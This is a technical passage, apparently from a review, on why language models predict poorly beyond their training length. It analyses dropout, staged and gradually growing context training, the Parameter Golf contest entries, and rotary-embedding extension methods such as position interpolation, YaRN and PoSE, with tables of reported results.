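Vasylenko and colleagues call this length-based overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Here, it keeps fitting sequences of the training length while getting worse on longer ones. Weight decay and dropout are both standard regularisation methods, used to reduce overfitting, but weight decay made this problem worse while dropout reduced it.

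Dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p during training and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the average stays the same. At test time it does nothing. Its usual place in a transformer is before a normalisation step, which divides the vector by its root mean square. Dropout leaves the mean of the numbers unchanged but increases their mean square, so the normalisation divides by too much. The next layer then sees a mean that is too small in training, by a factor of

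(1 + κ · p / (1 − p))^(−1/2)

where κ is the mean square of the part that dropout acts on, relative to that of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.91. When dropout stops at test time, the mean rises by about 10%, and the next layer has to work with inputs unlike those it trained on.

Placing dropout after the normalisation avoids this shift in the mean, but the variance is still too high during training. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore designed a version called VPAD, which rescales and shifts the result to correct both. In the models trained from scratch, dropout in the usual place gave a worse loss beyond T than training with neither dropout nor weight decay, while dropout after normalisation gave a better one. VPAD gave the lowest and flattest curve there, though its loss was slightly higher within the first 2,000 positions. Its RULER scores were 44.2 at 2,000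 tokens, 34.8 at 4,000 and 12.3 at 8,000.

They then applied dropout to SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, starting from a version with T = 4,000. Some of its layers use RoPE and others have no position encoding. They limited the RoPE layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens and trained the model for another billion tokens, without longer sequences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single-needle test and on RULER as a whole. All dropout variants use p = 0.3.

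| Further training | Needle, 8K | Needle, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| No dropout | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

However, VPAD lowered the RULER score at the training length by almost 6 points and the average on ordinary short tasks from 68.8 to 67.2. With p = 0.1, it slightly raised the short-task average, but the RULER score at 32,000 tokens was only 2.0. Finding a single needle at 64 times the training length is also much easier than most of RULER, where even the best variant's score fell by a third at 8,000 tokens.

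Position encoding alone does not easily explain these results. The RoPE layers could attend no further than 4,096 tokens back, so they processed no new distances at 8,000 tokens, but the models without dropout still failed. At that length, the first token, the usual attention sink, was outside the window of those layers, and this had never happened in training. Whether the models still worked after this change depended on how they were trained, since the variants with and without dropout had the same architecture and encoding.

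Two more results support this. Averaging the weights of ten successive versions of SmolLM3 raised the needle score at 8,000 tokens from 0 to 41.2, with the RoPE layers limited in the same way and no further training. Dropout also raised Mamba-2's needle score at 16,000 tokens, eight times its training length, from 0 to 100. Mamba-2 is a recurrent model with neither softmax attention nor a position encoding.

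Dilution remains an explanation alongside overfitting. In the 400-million-parameter models with weight decay, a form of entmax raised the RULER score at 4,000 tokens from 3.1 to 20.9. VPAD reached 34.8 with softmax and 37.3 with entmax. At 8,000 tokens, VPAD scored 12.3 with softmax and 21.6 with entmax. Length-dependent scaling also added to the benefit of dropout in a version of SmolLM3 with T = 8,000, raising VPAD's score at 512,000 tokens from 68.0 to 76.2 on tasks that require learning from many examples in the input.

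Vasylenko and colleagues do not identify what in the network becomes tied to the training length. Haviv and colleagues showed that transformers without a position encoding can learn positional information, so attention without an encoding might rely on an internal position estimate that is accurate only up to T. Overfitting would then be partly a position problem after all, though this would not explain the results for Mamba-2.

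### Sudden breaks and gradual declines

The mechanisms predict different shapes for the loss-by-position curve beyond T.

| Mechanism | What is new just beyond T | Expected curve |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained learned positions | A position vector with no training | Sudden jump at T |
| Unseen sinusoidal vectors | A vector slightly different from trained ones | Steep rise soon after T |
| Unseen rotary angles | A few token pairs at angles just outside the trained range | Rise from T that accelerates |
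| Dilution | One more competing token | Slow rise with no special change at T |
| Overfitting to length | Depends on the rest of the model | Flat early in training, steeper later |

Learned positions match the prediction, since accuracy in the copying task fell to near chance at the first longer length tested. The sinusoidal models of Press and colleagues broke down over the first few hundred positions beyond T. Their rotary model with T = 512 declined more slowly. Its non-overlapping scores imply a perplexity of about 26 over positions 713 to 1,012 and about 41 over positions 1,013 to 2,512.

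The T5 bias comes closest to pure dilution. In the sliding evaluation with a stride of 1, the loss of the model with T = 512 rose by 0.03 over the first 512 positions beyond T, then by about 0.10 to 0.15 for every further 512.

However, a gradual change inside the network can have a sudden effect, so the shape of a curve does not prove its cause. The models without a position encoding showed hardly any damage for 400 tokens beyond T and then collapsed, although the number of competing tokens grew steadily. Retrieval scores exaggerate the suddenness, because an answer stays correct until a wrong token scores higher than the right one. Many tests also compare only T with 2T. For example, SmolLM3's fall from 83.5 at 4,000 tokens to 0.1 at 8,000 could be a break at position 4,097 or a steep decline over the next few thousand positions.

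## What does training in stages do to the window edge?

Long sequences are slow to train on, so developers often start a model on short sequences and lengthen them later. In the main experiments, models trained this way predicted better over long windows than models trained on long sequences throughout, provided that enough long training followed the short stage. They did so even though staged training gives less practice at the late positions near the window edge, which supply nearly all of a sliding-window score.

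### Counting late predictions

Suppose a share p of the training tokens comes in sequences of length A and the rest in longer sequences of length B. The short sequences have no positions past A. In a full sequence of length B, a fraction 1 − A/B of the predictions are past A. The share of all training predictions past position A is therefore

(1 − p) · (1 − A/B)

For a position k between A and B, the share of training tokens past k is (1 − p)(1 − k/B). As before, this is also the number of token pairs at distance k per training token.

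In *Shortformer*, Press and colleagues trained models first on short sequences and then on sequences of 3,072 tokens, for a total of 205 epochs (passes through the training text). Every epoch has the same number of tokens, so p is the share of epochs in the short stage. With 50 epochs at 128 tokens, p is 0.24 and the formula gives 72%. With 200 such epochs, it gives 2%. The table also shows the share of predictions in the last 512 positions of the long window and the perplexity after training, measured on non-overlapping windows of 3,072 tokens.

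| Epochs at 128 tokens | Predictions past position 128 | Predictions in the last 512 positions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 16.7% | 18.65 |
| 25 | 84% | 14.6% | 17.58 |
| 50 | 72% | 12.6% | 17.52 |
| 100 | 49% | 8.5% | 17.62 |
| 150 | 26% | 4.5% | 17.98 |
| 175 | 14% | 2.4% | 18.57 |

The best staged model got a quarter less training at late positions than the unstaged one, but its perplexity was 1.13 lower, almost five times the standard deviation between runs (0.24). Its training also took 13% less time. Even 150 epochs on short sequences gave a clear improvement, and the advantage disappeared only at 175. Press and colleagues tried up to six stages, but no schedule did better than the two-stage one. On a collection of books, staging lowered perplexity from 14.52 to 13.19.

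The length of the short sequences matters as well as the number of short epochs. After 175 short epochs, the final perplexity was 21.16 for a model that started at 32 tokens, 19.51 at 64, 18.57 at 128 and 18.08 at 1,024. All four had the same amount of training on the last 512 positions. But the model that started at 32 tokens had only 30 epochs to learn to use context longer than a sentence or two, while the one that started at 1,024 had already learned to use most of a page. The exposure formula only counts predictions, so it doesn't account for how much the model still has to learn.

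### A suspicious set of scores

With 200 short epochs, only five remain for the long stage, and the reported perplexities look very poor. They also look very similar to those of models trained without a long stage, each evaluated without overlap at its own short length.

| Short length | 200 short epochs, then 5 at 3,072 | Short length only |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.38 | 35.37 |
| 64 | 28.03 | 28.03 |
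| 128 | 23.80 | 23.81 |
| 256 | 21.45 | 21.45 |
| 512 | 19.63 | 20.10 |
| 1,024 | 18.56 | 19.11 |
| 1,536 | 18.84 | 19.05 |

Up to 256 tokens, the two columns agree to within 0.01. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if the staged scores came from 3,072-token windows. Five epochs at the new length would have changed the weights, and the average prediction would have had about 1,500 tokens of context, instead of 16 for the shortest model.

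Press and colleagues do not explain the match. Quite plausibly, their training program kept the version of each model with the best validation score, measured at the sequence length in use at the time. If a model never beat its best short-stage score during the long stage, the reported number would be a short-window score from before the switch. The models that started at 512 tokens or more also fit this guess, since five long epochs could easily have been enough for them to improve on their short-stage scores.

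If the guess is right, these scores show that five epochs, or about 500 million tokens, were too few for the models that started at 256 tokens or less. The scores do not measure how badly those models predicted at late positions. The decline between 125 and 175 short epochs is better evidence that a short stage can last too long.

### The edge after a short first stage

Non-overlapping scores cannot show whether staging helped at the window edge. With a sliding window and a stride of 512, the best staged model had a perplexity of 16.89, compared with 17.92 for the unstaged model. Press and colleagues also trained models with different input lengths in the second stage. Each model first trained for 50 epochs at 128 tokens, and was evaluated at its second-stage length with a stride of 1. The table compares these scores with those of unstaged models trained at the same lengths.

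| Final training length | Unstaged perplexity, S = 1 | Staged perplexity, S = 1 | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.86 | 18.72 | 0.007 |
| 512 | 18.41 | 18.04 | 0.020 |
| 1,024 | 17.97 | 17.58 | 0.022 |
| 1,536 | 18.14 | 17.30 | 0.047 |
| 3,072 | 17.92 | 17.01 | 0.052 |

Staged training lowered perplexity at the last position in the window at every training length, and most at the longest. Increasing the training length from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens lowered perplexity there by 0.57 with staging but only 0.05 without it. The staged model apparently learned to use distant text that the unstaged model made little use of. The unstaged model had about a third more training at late positions, so a lack of training there cannot explain its higher perplexity.

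The staged model seems slightly weaker at the very end of the window. Reducing the stride from 512 to 1 raised its perplexity from 16.89 to 17.01, so its loss at the last position was 0.007 above its average over the last 512. Compared with the unstaged model, staging lowered the loss by 0.063 on average over the window, but by only 0.059 over the last 512 positions and 0.052 at the last one.

Press and colleagues conjecture that the average context in training, about 1,536 tokens, makes the model concentrate on predictions in the centre of the input. The average does not imply this, because a full sequence contains one prediction at every position. The centre therefore gets no more training than the end, and the short stage adds training only at the first 128 positions. In *Train Short, Test Long*, a later model with sinusoidal encoding, trained without stages, showed a similar rise in perplexity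 when the stride fell to 1, so staging need not be the cause. The effect is small, at 0.7% of perplexity.

### Growing the window gradually

The switch in *Shortformer* was abrupt: 128 tokens in one batch and 3,072 in the next. *SkyLadder*, by Zhu and colleagues, lengthens the context a little at a time. The training sequences always have their full length, but a mask cuts each one into blocks of w tokens, and a token can attend only within its own block. With w = 4, the sixth token sees the fifth and itself. In effect, the model trains on separate sequences of w tokens. (In sliding-window attention, by contrast, the sixth token would also see the third and fourth.) The block length grows as

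w(t) = min( w_e, w_s + ⌊αt⌋ )

where t is the training step, w_s is the starting length, w_e is the final length and α is the rate of growth. With α = 1/8, the blocks gain one token every eight steps. Starting from 32 tokens, they reach 8,192 about two-thirds of the way through a run of 100,000 steps.

Zhu and colleagues varied the rate in models with 120 million parameters and measured validation loss with 512 and 8,192 tokens of context. The second column of the table is calculated from the schedule.

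| Growth rate α | Training predictions in the last 512 positions | Loss, 512-token context | Loss, 8,192-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule | 6.3% | 2.780 | 2.549 |
| 1 | 5.8% | 2.751 | 2.522 |
| 1/2 | 5.3% | 2.741 | 2.514 |
| 1/4 | 4.3% | 2.740 | 2.515 |
| 1/8 | 2.3% | 2.732 | 2.519 |
| 1/10 | 1.3% | 2.732 | 2.522 |
| 1/12 | 0.3% | 2.729 | 2.526 |

With the slowest schedule, the model got about one-twentieth of the usual training at the last 512 positions, but its loss over the long context was 0.023 lower than without a schedule. Slowing the growth from α = 1/2 to α = 1/12 lowers the loss with short contexts by 0.012 and raises the loss with long contexts by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues treat differences above 0.01 as significant.

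If the long-context losses are averages over whole windows, the doubling formula gives a loss on the second half of the window of 2.508 without a schedule, 2.477 with α = 1/2 and 2.495 with α = 1/12. The loss at late positions would then be about 0.018 higher with the slowest schedule (α = 1/12) than with the best one (α = 1/2), but still about 0.013 lower than without a schedule.

The starting length also affects the result, though it hardly changes the number of late predictions. With α = 1/4, the 8,192-token loss was 2.508 when the blocks started at 8 tokens and 2.527 when they started at 256. Starting with very short contexts seems to teach the model something that later helps with long ones. In *Shortformer*, a first stage of 32 tokens did slightly worse than one of 128, but those models spent at least 25 epochs at the short length, whereas a growing window passes through it quickly.

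### An abrupt switch or too little long training?

In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to a final context length of 32,768 tokens. Some schedules increased the length smoothly, by different rules. Another followed common practice, with 97 billion tokens of training at a context length of 4,096 and then 3 billion at the full length. The table shows average accuracy on long-context tasks, including retrieval and answering questions from many documents. The share of predictions past position 4,096 is again calculated from the schedules.

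| Schedule | Training predictions past position 4,096 | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full length throughout | 88% | 9.7% |
| Sinusoidal (fast growth, then slower) | 73% | 14.2% |
| Linear | 68% | 13.5% |
| Linear, in steps of 1,024 tokens | 67% | 13.3% |
| Exponential (slow growth, then faster) | 41% | 11.5% |
| 4,096 tokens, then a switch at the end | 3% | 2.7% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes of context harm performance. But the model with the abrupt switch also had by far the least training on long contexts, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Among the schedules that started short, accuracy exactly follows the amount of long-context training late in the run. The results in *Shortformer* also count against abruptness as the cause, since a 24-fold jump in length worked well there when 155 epochs followed it. The small size of the last stage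 is a more likely cause. It made up 3% of training, close to the 2% that remains after 200 short epochs in *Shortformer*.

The model trained at full length throughout had the most training at late positions but did worse than every model trained on a gradual schedule. The order of the lengths evidently matters too. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running the 64-billion-token growth phase from long to short, keeping the same mixture of lengths and the same final stage of 36 billion tokens at 8,192. Long-context accuracy was 10.7%, compared with 12.3% for the normal order and 11.1% for no schedule, so the benefit comes from starting short rather than from the mixture of lengths.

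Their cyclic schedules come closest to showing the damage and its repair in a single model. The context grew to 8,192 tokens, fell back to 32 and grew again. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens rose significantly during long periods of training on short contexts, but recovered each time the context returned to full length. The final losses, between 2.521 and 2.532, were all lower than the unstaged model's 2.549.

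Starting with short contexts may help because the model learns to concentrate its attention before it has many tokens to choose from, which would reduce score dilution at late positions. Zhu and colleagues found that attention in their scheduled models was more concentrated than in the baseline, and that the attention sink on the first token appeared later and stayed weaker. This evidence is correlational, and the benefit depends on model size. With an 8,192-token final length, the schedule lowered long-context accuracy from 5.8% to 5.1% in the 120-million-parameter model, made no difference at 360 million and raised it from 15.8% to 19.3% at 3 billion.

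### Random windows

A developer can also shorten the attention windows and keep the sequences long. The model then makes predictions at every position from the start of training, but layers with a short window never compare distant tokens. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* (Cabannes et al., 2026) studies this in SWAX, a model that combines sliding-window attention with xLSTM, a recurrent layer that carries a memory through the text.

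Short windows improved the recurrent layers' long-term memory. A wide window can leave these layers poorly trained, because they get little training in storing facts that the attention layers can retrieve. But windows that were too short hurt performance even on short texts. Cabannes and colleagues therefore varied the window size at random during training, and the resulting models significantly outperformed models with ordinary window attention on both short and long tasks.

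The recurrent layers in SWAX carry information across the whole sequence, so the result may not apply to an ordinary transformer, where distant tokens can affect the prediction only through attention.

### Mixed lengths in the Parameter Golf contest

Parameter Golf, the small-model contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed, produced many informal experiments with sequence length. OpenAI ran the contest in spring 2026 and asked participants to minimise bits per byte on a fixed sample of web text. The model and its training code could take up no more than 16 megabytes together, and training was limited to ten minutes on eight H100 processors. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, the vast majority with help from AI coding agents. By the deadline, the best verified score had fallen from 1.2244 to 1.058.

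According to the FAQ *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, the rules allowed any sequence length at test time and set a separate ten-minute limit for evaluation. Participants could therefore gain from long windows, but only if they could fit in enough training on long sequences.

Gusanidas (2026) trained a model on two sequence lengths at once in *Record*, the contest's pull request 1212 on GitHub. Some processors used sequences of 2,048 tokens and others 6,144, and each training step combined their results. Five of the model's twelve layers used sliding-window attention with a 512-token window to reduce the computation needed for the long sequences. Preliminary runs on four processors gave the following scores after the weights were compressed.

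| Training lengths | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 2,048 on all four | 1.1417 |
| 6,144 on all four | 1.1360 |
| 2,048 on three, 6,144 on one | 1.1292 |

Gusanidas reports the mixed model's score with a window of 6,144 tokens but does not give the window for the other two models. If the 2,048-token model was also evaluated with a window of 6,144, it ran at three times its training length. If its window was 2,048, more of its predictions had little context. Either would make its score worse, so its higher score is weak evidence about the value of mixing lengths.

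The comparison with the pure 6,144-token model is fairer if that model was evaluated at its own training length, but the two models still differ in other ways. Long sequences take longer to process, so the mixed model completed more training steps in the same time. Gusanidas also reports that using more processors for long sequences gave a lower loss before compression but worse results after it. The mixed model's advantage may therefore come from weights that survive compression better rather than from better learning of late positions.

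The final submission used five processors to train on sequences of 2,048 tokens and three to train on sequences of 6,144. Its settings assign two-thirds of the training tokens to the short sequences, so by the exposure formula 22% of the training predictions were past position 2,048. Gusanidas evaluated it with a window of 6,144 and a stride of 128. After the first window, only the last 128 positions were scored, and these had supplied just 0.7% of the training predictions. The average over five runs was 1.1108, well below the 1.1250 that the same models scored in the contest's standard evaluation before compression. Having so few training predictions at the last positions evidently did not ruin the model's predictions there, but these two averages do not show how level the loss curve was near the edge.

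Later entries changed more things at once. andrewbaggio1, in another *Record*, raised the evaluation length from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens without lengthening the training sequences and reached 1.05855. With a few hours of the contest left, simonbissonnette (2026), in a later *Record*, submitted a model trained in three stages, with sequences of 1,024 tokens for the first 10% of the training time, 2,048 until 70% and 3,072 for the rest. It reached 1.05759 at an evaluation length of 3,072. About 10% of its training predictions were past position 2,048, if tokens were proportional to training time.

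Neither score isolates the effect of sequence length. Both submissions used test-time training, which adjusts the model on text it has already scored, and both changed how that adjustment works, along with other settings. The three-stage entry's gain of 0.001 bits per byte over the other entry could come from any of these differences.

### When short-context scores hide a weak extension

Large models are usually trained mostly on sequences of a few thousand tokens, with a brief extension to long contexts at the end. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) examined how choices made before that extension affect its success. They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 140 billion tokens each, in sequences of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Every model then got the same extension: 10 billion tokens in sequences of about 64,000, with the base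 of the rotary embedding adjusted.

By the exposure formula, about 3% of each model's training predictions were past position 32,000. Despite this equal exposure, scores at that length on HELMET, a set of tasks such as retrieval, question answering and learning from examples, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The differences came largely from four design choices:

- normalising the queries and keys, or placing normalisation after each sublayer
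- letting several attention heads share keys and values
- using sliding-window attention in three of every four layers
- pretraining at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

A shorter pretraining length lowered scores by only one or two points on average. Sliding-window attention had a similarly small effect in a model where every head had its own keys and values, but lowered scores by about nine points where heads shared them. The number of the four choices a model used explained 67% of the variation in the long-context scores. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from combining several restrictions on attention.

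Short-context measurements were weak predictors of later long-context scores. The training loss at the end of pretraining explained 29% of the variation in those scores, and the average over 16 standard benchmarks explained 17%. Even scores on the 8,192-token version of HELMET, measured before extension, explained only 32%. The loss at the end of the extension explained just 6%.

Perplexity can be informative if it is computed only on tokens whose prediction requires distant text. Bertsch and colleagues also used LongPPL, which is computed this way, and its results closely tracked those on the long-context tasks. An ordinary sliding-window score weights every token at the edge equally, so a low loss there does not show that the model can find a particular fact 30,000 tokens back.

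More training on long sequences did not remove the differences between architectures. Bertsch and colleagues repeated the extension with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens for three of the architectures. All three improved with more data, but the worst one after 50 billion tokens was still behind the Llama 3 architecture after 1 billion. This was despite about 13% of the worst one's training predictions being past position 32,000, compared with 0.4% for the Llama model.

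### How much long training is enough?

Staged training harms the edge if the short stage comes last or if the long stage after it has too few tokens for what the model still has to learn. No single minimum number of tokens holds across the experiments. In *Shortformer*, a model that started at 128 tokens matched the unstaged one with 30 epochs at 3,072 tokens (about 3.1 billion tokens, or 15% of training) and was clearly better with 55. In the *SkyLadder* experiments, 3 billion tokens were far too few to take a model from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The Llama architecture in OlmPool made a larger jump with 1 billion.

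Differences in training text may explain part of that last contrast. Bertsch and colleagues extended their models on data assembled for long contexts, while Zhu and colleagues packed ordinary web pages into long sequences. Most web pages are much shorter than 32,768 tokens, so the distant context at late positions in those sequences would often contain only unrelated pages, and the exposure formula overstates the value of those positions. The OlmPool models were also several times larger, and their extension included a change to the rotary embedding, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

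The sequence length used in the final stage matters, as well as the number of tokens. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, the ProLong paper, that training on sequences longer than the evaluation window improves performance within that window.

Counting token pairs suggests why. If the final training length equals the evaluation window W, the training text contains one pair at distance 7W/8 for every eight tokens. If the final length is 2W, it contains nine such pairs for every sixteen tokens, or 4.5 times as many per token. Position W gets half as much training, because the model makes a prediction there once every 2W tokens instead of once every W. Training on long distances, or on long contexts in general, therefore explains a benefit from the longer sequences more easily than training on the exact positions that the sliding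 window scores.

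## Which repairs restore prediction at the window edge?

Training a new model on longer sequences takes the most compute of the repairs for poor prediction at the window edge. Other repairs change the position encoding at test time or briefly train an existing model further. STRING, attention scaling and dropout, all discussed above, are examples. To be worth using, a repaired model should predict better than the unmodified model does with a window no longer than its training length T, since that option needs no further training or changes to the model.

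### Slowing the rotations

Rotary embedding (RoPE) fails beyond the training length T partly because its slowly rotating dimension pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed multiplying every position by T/W, where W is the window length, before computing the angles. With T = 1,024 and W = 2,048, position 2,048 gets the angles of position 1,024, and position 3 gets those of position 1.5.

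The argument for interpolation treats the attention score between a given query and key as a smooth function of distance. In a numerical example, a curve that stayed between about −1 and 1 at trained distances exceeded 8,000 outside them. A smooth curve can change little between two neighbouring trained distances. The upper bound for interpolated scores is about 600 times smaller than the one for extrapolated scores, though a worst-case bound is weak evidence of how well the model will predict.

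The drawback is that interpolation moves neighbouring tokens closer together. In an attention head with 64 pairs and the usual base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by 57.3° per token in training but only 28.6° after interpolation. The token two places back now has the angles that the previous token used to have, so a head that learned to attend to the previous token may attend to the wrong token. The slowest pair turns by less than 0.01° per token, so halving that step hardly matters. The total angle matters more for this pair, and interpolation keeps it within the trained range.

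NTK-aware scaling, which a Reddit user called bloc97 posted in 2023, therefore slows the pairs by different amounts. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of what networks learn easily.) It raises the base of the rotary embedding so that, in a head with 64 pairs, pair r turns at

(T/W)^(r/63)

times its former speed. The fastest pair keeps its speed and the slowest gets the full reduction. But the slow pairs in between get less than the full reduction, so they still leave the trained range. With T = 1,024, pairs 36 to 63 never complete a turn in training, and at a distance of 2,048 all of them except the last reach new angles.

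*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by counting how many turns each pair makes within T tokens. Pairs that make less than one turn rotate at T/W times their original speed, pairs that make more than 32 keep their speed, and pairs in between get a mixture of the two speeds. YaRN also sharpens attention by multiplying the attention scores by (0.1 · ln(W/T) + 1)², which is 1.14 when the window doubles. The table shows all three methods for a fast, a middle and a slow pair.

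| | Pair 0, turn per token | Pair 40, angle at the longest distance | Pair 63, angle at the longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 1,024 tokens | 57.3° | 186° | 6.8° |
| No repair, 2,048 tokens | 57.3° | 371° | 13.6° |
| Position interpolation | 28.6° | 186° | 6.8° |
| NTK-aware scaling | 57.3° | 239° | 6.8° |
| YaRN | 57.3° | 186° | 6.8° |

### Scores without extra training

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on ten long documents from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical texts. They used LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model with T = 2,048, and set each method for a window of 4,096 tokens without further training.

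| Method | Perplexity, W = 2,048 | Perplexity, W = 4,096 | Implied perplexity, positions 2,049–4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | not reported | – |
| Position interpolation | 4.36 | 3.90 | 3.5 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 4.08 | 5.97 | 8.7 |
| YaRN | 4.07 | 3.67 | 3.3 |

These results are consistent with how each method changes the rotation angles. Interpolation hurts prediction most at the original length, where it changes the angles between neighbouring tokens. NTK-aware scaling fails on the longer window, where the middle pairs reach angles not seen in training. Setting NTK-aware scaling for 8,192 tokens instead lowered its perplexity at 4,096 to 3.84 but raised it at 2,048 to 4.27.

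Peng and colleagues describe the test as a sliding window with a stride of 256, but they also cut each document to the window length, W. A document of W tokens needs only one pass, and every position in it counts toward the score, so these are in effect non-overlapping scores. The last column comes from the doubling formula, which suits this case well because both tests begin with the same 2,048 tokens.

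With YaRN, later positions do better than earlier ones, so the collapse beyond T is gone. The model may still not be using text more than 2,048 tokens back, since an unmodified model with a 2,048-token sliding window would also have plenty of context for those predictions. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, on inputs of up to twice the training length. Untrained YaRN behaved much like a model with its input cropped to T tokens. Both kept their perplexity, but neither could retrieve information from far back.

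Gelberg and colleagues argue that no rescaling of this kind can avoid the problem. To stay within the trained range, the rescaling has to further slow the pairs that already rotate slowly, and the heads that match tokens by content rely mostly on those pairs. The change in angle grows with distance, so attention shifts most for the distant tokens that the longer window was supposed to make usable.

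### Adding a short round of training

Interpolation works much better if the model then trains briefly with the new positions. Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B to 8,192 tokens and tested it on PG-19 books with a true sliding window and a stride of 256. The token counts in the table are calculated from their batch sizes and step counts.

| Repair | Extra training tokens | W = 2,048 | W = 4,096 | W = 8,192 |
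|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Interpolation only | 0 | not reported | not reported | 16.10 |
| Training only | 5.2 billion | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 |
| Interpolation and training | 0.5 billion | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 |

Most of the improvement came in the first 0.1 billion tokens of training, which brought the interpolated model from 16.10 to 7.12. Training without interpolation also removed the collapse, but the model still did worse with more context. After 10,000 steps, it could find a hidden number only up to 2,560 tokens back, while the interpolated model could do so over the full 8,192 tokens after 200 steps.

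Ordinary continued training did much better in *Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences* (Karypis, McAuley and Karypis, 2023). The experiment used a 140-million-parameter version of Pythia, a rotary model, with T = 2,048 and a perplexity of 8.61 at that length before the extension. Continued training on longer sequences, using at most about 1.6 billion tokens, lowered its non-overlapping perplexity from 30.69 to 7.40 at 4,096 tokens and from 176.24 to 7.35 at 8,192. The model was far smaller than LLaMA and trained on scientific papers like those in the test, so interpolation may be less necessary for small models or familiar text. The non-overlapping averages would also hide a mild weakness at the window edge.

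Near the window edge, perplexity in Chen and colleagues' interpolated models barely improves or gets slightly worse. The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, improved perplexity by only 0.01. A model extended to 16,384 tokens scored 6.82 at 8,192 and 6.83 at 16,384, and the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, got worse between 4,096 and 8,192 (5.32 to 5.37). This fits the ProLong finding that training on sequences longer than the evaluation window helps.

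Chen and colleagues also report a sharper rise, which they do not explain. On Proof-pile, the 7B model extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 2.24 with a window of 16,384 but 2.48 with the full window. They cut these documents to 32,768 tokens. If every position in the first window was scored, as is usual, the first half of each document had the same loss in both tests, so the loss on the second half must have risen by about 0.20. The 13B model shows a similar rise on Proof-pile, but neither model shows one on PG-19.

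Larger extensions worsen performance more at the original length. Peng and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on about 0.8 billion tokens for a 16-fold extension, to 32,768 tokens. Interpolation raised perplexity at 2,048 tokens from 4.05 to 5.70, and YaRN raised it to 4.19. At 32,768 tokens, perplexity was 3.57 with interpolation and 2.77 with YaRN, again with one pass per document. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with short questions, the original model scored 35.7, the interpolated model 25.9 and the YaRN model 30.0.

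### Long positions in short sequences

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, but a developer can give a short sequence the position numbers of a long one. Ruoss and colleagues proposed randomised positions in 2023. With T = 1,024 and W = 2,048, each training sequence gets 1,024 different numbers, chosen at random from the 2,048 available and arranged in increasing order. The gap between neighbouring tokens varies but averages about two places.

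Randomisation gives every row of a learned position table some training. Singh and colleagues point out that this removes the cause of the failure they analysed.

*PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps most neighbouring tokens at adjacent positions. Its skip-wise method splits each sequence into two chunks and adds one random skip to every position in the second. For instance, the first 400 tokens could keep positions 1–400 while the other 624 move from 401–1,024 to 1,101–1,724. Tokens in different chunks are then between 701 and 1,723 places apart. The split and the skip change with every sequence, so over many sequences training covers all the distances in the longer window.

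The PoSE experiments extended LLaMA 7B's context window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, using position interpolation in every case. The table gives perplexity on long US government reports, measured with a sliding window and a stride of 1,024.

| Training | Extra training tokens | W = 2,048 | W = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 4.74 | over 1,000 |
| Full-length sequences | 1.05 billion | 4.87 | 4.59 |
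| Skip-wise positions | 0.13 billion | 4.84 | 4.60 |
| Randomised positions | 0.13 billion | 11.63 | 15.16 |

Skip-wise training nearly matched full-length training with an eighth of the tokens. On Proof-pile, though, it fell further behind towards the window edge. Its perplexity was 2.95 at 2,048 tokens, against 2.93 for full-length training, and 2.60 against 2.53 at 16,384.

Randomised positions did badly here, but this was a hard test for the method. Ruoss and colleagues designed it for training from scratch, and an eightfold extension leaves large, irregular gaps between neighbouring position numbers. Karypis and colleagues extended the small Pythia model to twice its original context length and got a non-overlapping perplexity of 8.02 with randomised positions. They got 7.45 with their own method, which joins four pieces of a long document and keeps each piece's original position numbers.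 At four times the original length, randomised positions gave 11.69 and their method gave 7.21.

Karypis and colleagues credit the difference to their method's use of text that really is far apart, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the two chunks came from distant parts of a document or were adjacent text with a gap in the numbering. The better results more likely come from unbroken numbering within each chunk, which preserves what the model learned about neighbouring tokens.

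### Rotations with too little training

YaRN assumes that a pair needs the full slowdown only if it never completes a turn in training. *LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that some pairs that do complete a turn also need it, because they have trained too little on part of the turn. Li attributes this to how few training samples have real long-distance dependence.

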